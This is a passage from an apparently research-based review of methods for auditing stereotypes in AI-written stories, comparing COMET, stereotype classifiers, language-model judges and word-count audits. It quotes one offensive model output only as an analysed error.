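The best model was reasonably good at recognising offensive posts, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 79%. Its score for recognising posts aimed at a group was 70%. It was worse at writing out the stereotype unless the post used similar words. In one post, a Black student misses the wastebasket with a paper ball, and his teacher tells him he is a disgrace to his race. The workers explained that this relies on a stereotype about Black people and basketball, but the model generated "black people are trash". It named no target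 for a post by someone who disliked all-female casts but had never noticed the many films without women.

Such a model is poorly suited to finding the stereotypes that COMET audits have found. Workers answered the question about groups only if they thought a post might be offensive, so the training data contain few examples of stereotypes in inoffensive text, such as a story about a kind mother. The model also judges each text alone, while the bias lies in the pattern across stories.

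The model also has to know which group a text is about, so anonymising the text would defeat the purpose, and contamination is hard to avoid. In the wastebasket example, the model's answer seems to depend more on the word "black" than on anything in the scene.

More recent work hasn't settled on a standard method. Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025), in *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, searched more than 6,000 papers, found about 139 on the subject and called it "an emerging field".

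### Asking a language model

A large language model can read the whole story, including names and relationships, so it should be able to work out that the boyfriend is the one pretending to like the spaghetti, which COMET might miss. An auditor can also ask it about things COMET's relations don't cover, such as whether the woman in the parking scene seems capable.

How well language-model judges agree with people depends on the task. In *FairI Tales* (2025), a test of stereotypes in Indian contexts, judges agreed with people over 90% of the time on whether a response matched a group with the stereotype expected for it. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and two people judged 150 responses, and the model agreed with the people about as closely as they agreed with each other.

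Judges did less well on questions about characters in stories. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compared two judges with the majority view of four people on 100 stories. The judges agreed with the majority 82% and 86% of the time on how a story divided status between its characters, but only about 69% of the time on who the main character was. An auditor who replaces COMET with a judge therefore still has to check that the judge has identified the right main character.

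The lowest agreement comes from *Once Upon a Bias*, where the language model GPT Astra-6 rated the same 50 pairs of stories as the three people, on the same criteria. Its agreement with their median rating ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 across the four qualities, on a weighted kappa scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deciding which of two similar stories emphasises warmth more is probably harder than checking for a stereotype that the auditor has already named.

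The correlation of 0.67 for communion doesn't show that word counts are better than the judge, because rank correlation and weighted kappa measure different things. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings, whereas weighted kappa also falls when a judge uses the scale differently from people. Suppose people rate five pairs −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, and a judge rates them −2, −2, 0, 2 and 2. The rank correlation is 1, but the weighted kappa is 0.55.

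A language-model judge that is given names and pronouns can apply its own gender stereotypes to the story. As with COMET, an auditor can test for this by swapping or removing names. If the judge comes from the same model family as the model that wrote the story, it may also share that model's stereotypes and fail to flag them.

Other irrelevant features also affect judges' scores. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models score answers to test questions, then changed only the framing, for example by attributing an answer to GPT-2 or adding that most reviewers had found it unhelpful. Such negative cues greatly lowered the scores. The study concerns answer quality, but an auditor who compares human-written and machine-written stories should leave authorship out of the judge's prompt.

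### Typos that create bias

Ryu and colleagues tested how spelling mistakes affect judgments of bias. One of their 42 questions describes two employees working a double shift, one of whom is exhausted by noon, and ends with "Who lacked the stamina?" They combined each question with 91 pairs of names and had a small Llama model answer all 3,822 versions. Four judges then decided whether each answer pointed to the first person, the second or neither. A verdict of "neither" counted as neutral, and any other verdict counted as biased.

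They then added typos, informal spelling or broken punctuation to the answers and compared each judge's new verdict with its verdict on the clean text. The table shows the results at the noise level they considered closest to real user text. The flip rate is the percentage of verdicts that changed, and its range covers all five kinds of noise. The last two columns cover typos only.

| Judge | Flip rate | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
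|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.7–1.8% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7–2.1% | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5–6.3% | 112 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3–12.3% | 240 | 2 |

The ratio of 120 to 1 comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Typos raised the share of answers it judged biased from about 45% to 51%, but raised GPT-5.4's share by less than 0.2 percentage points. A few odd questions can't explain Llama's result, because false findings of bias were more common than missed bias in 41 of the 42 questions when Ryu and colleagues combined all three kinds of mistake.

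Gender was the least affected of the seven categories in this combined test. Across the four judges, 39 verdicts changed from neutral to biased for gender, compared with 102 for religion. The problem is therefore probably smaller in an audit of gender stereotypes than in one of religious stereotypes.

Ryu and colleagues measured how stable the judges' verdicts were, but didn't check whether the verdicts on the clean text were right or whether the person a judge picked was the one the stereotype would suggest. Some verdicts may have changed for reasons unrelated to stereotypes, such as a judge matching a misspelled name to the wrong person. The result still matters for an audit, because a judge whose verdict depends on spelling can make one set of stories look more biased than another.

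In its clean answers, Llama-3.1-8B also favoured one position, choosing the second person 29.7% of the time and the first only 15.1%, although another model had labelled the answers as evenly split. An auditor who asks a judge to compare two stories should therefore show it each pair in both orders.

### What other recent audits measure

Several audits from 2025 and 2026 measure which gender appears in stories. This is easier to establish than how characters come across. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) counted male and female terms in children's stories. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* used the names of main characters in stories about 106 occupations, and *Neutrality Bites* used the pronouns for talking animals.

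| Audit | Stories | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Masoudian and colleagues | 148,082, from five models | without a requested trait, four models used more male terms, by 39 to 47 percentage points |
| *More Women, Same Stereotypes* | 7,950 from each of ten models | women typically the main character in 65% to over 80% of stories |
| *Neutrality Bites* | 23,800, from six models | 2.2% of animals female, 40.6% male |

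The audits used different prompts, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. All three included GPT-4o, which favoured male terms in the children's stories but wrote mostly about women in the stories about occupations. A language model's gender preference in one kind of story therefore doesn't reliably predict its preference in other kinds.

Two of these audits also provide evidence about stereotypes. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* found that all ten models ordered occupations from most female to most male in a way that was closer to people's stereotypes than to the US workforce. So a model can make most of its lawyers women and still have a higher share of women among its nurses.

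Masoudian and colleagues requested a trait and measured the gender balance, whereas a COMET audit starts with a character's gender and examines which traits the story implies. In GPT-4o's stories, the lead of male terms over female terms shrank by 21 percentage points when the trait was stereotypically female, such as empathy, and grew by 10 points when it was stereotypically male, such as assertiveness. Because the researchers counted terms across the whole story, the results don't show which character had the trait.

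None of these three methods would detect the stereotype in stories that have equal numbers of female and male engineers but in which only the women worry about whether their colleagues like them. COMET is better suited to this case because its inferences describe characters' feelings and motives.

### Is COMET still worth using?

Nobody seems to have published a COMET audit of machine-written stories since 2024. Masoudian and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' audit as among the work most similar to their own, but they counted words instead of using COMET. COMET still has some advantages, although other methods now share most of them.

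COMET answers the same questions about every sentence, and none of them mentions gender or stereotypes. Asking a language-model judge which story shows more agency can reveal what the auditor is looking for. An auditor could instead give a current language model COMET's questions and the same anonymised sentences, and score the answers in the same way. This would keep the questions fixed and probably reduce the errors.

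The 2020 version of COMET has about 400 million parameters and runs on modest hardware. But Huang and colleagues' method uses six relations, so a five-sentence story needs 30 requests, while a language-model judge can process the whole story in one. COMET's modest hardware needs are also less of an advantage now that small language models can run locally.

With the same weights and beam search, COMET should generate the same phrases every time. Companies can change or withdraw commercial language models, which is why *Once Upon a Bias* lists the exact version of each model. An auditor can avoid this problem by using a language-model judge with downloadable weights. Ryu and colleagues ran three such judges with greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling.

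COMET's ATOMIC training data are published, so if COMET generates "caring" for a cook, an auditor can look up what ATOMIC's workers wrote about cooking. This isn't possible with a commercial judge whose training data are secret. The workers' answers only partly explain COMET's output, since it also learned from the text used to pretrain GPT or BART. Word lists and verb lexicons are more transparent still, because an auditor can read every entry that affects the score.

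None of these advantages shows that COMET's inferences match readers' impressions. No study covered here compares COMET, a word list, a verb lexicon and a language-model judge against human ratings of the same stories. An auditor needs human labels to correct the results anyway, and can use them to make this comparison and choose the method that matches them most closely.

Word counts can reduce the need for human ratings much more for some qualities than for others. If the rank correlations in *Once Upon a Bias* are close to ordinary correlations, combining its word counts with human ratings through weighted prediction-powered inference would require about 45% fewer ratings for communion but only about 6% fewer for agency.
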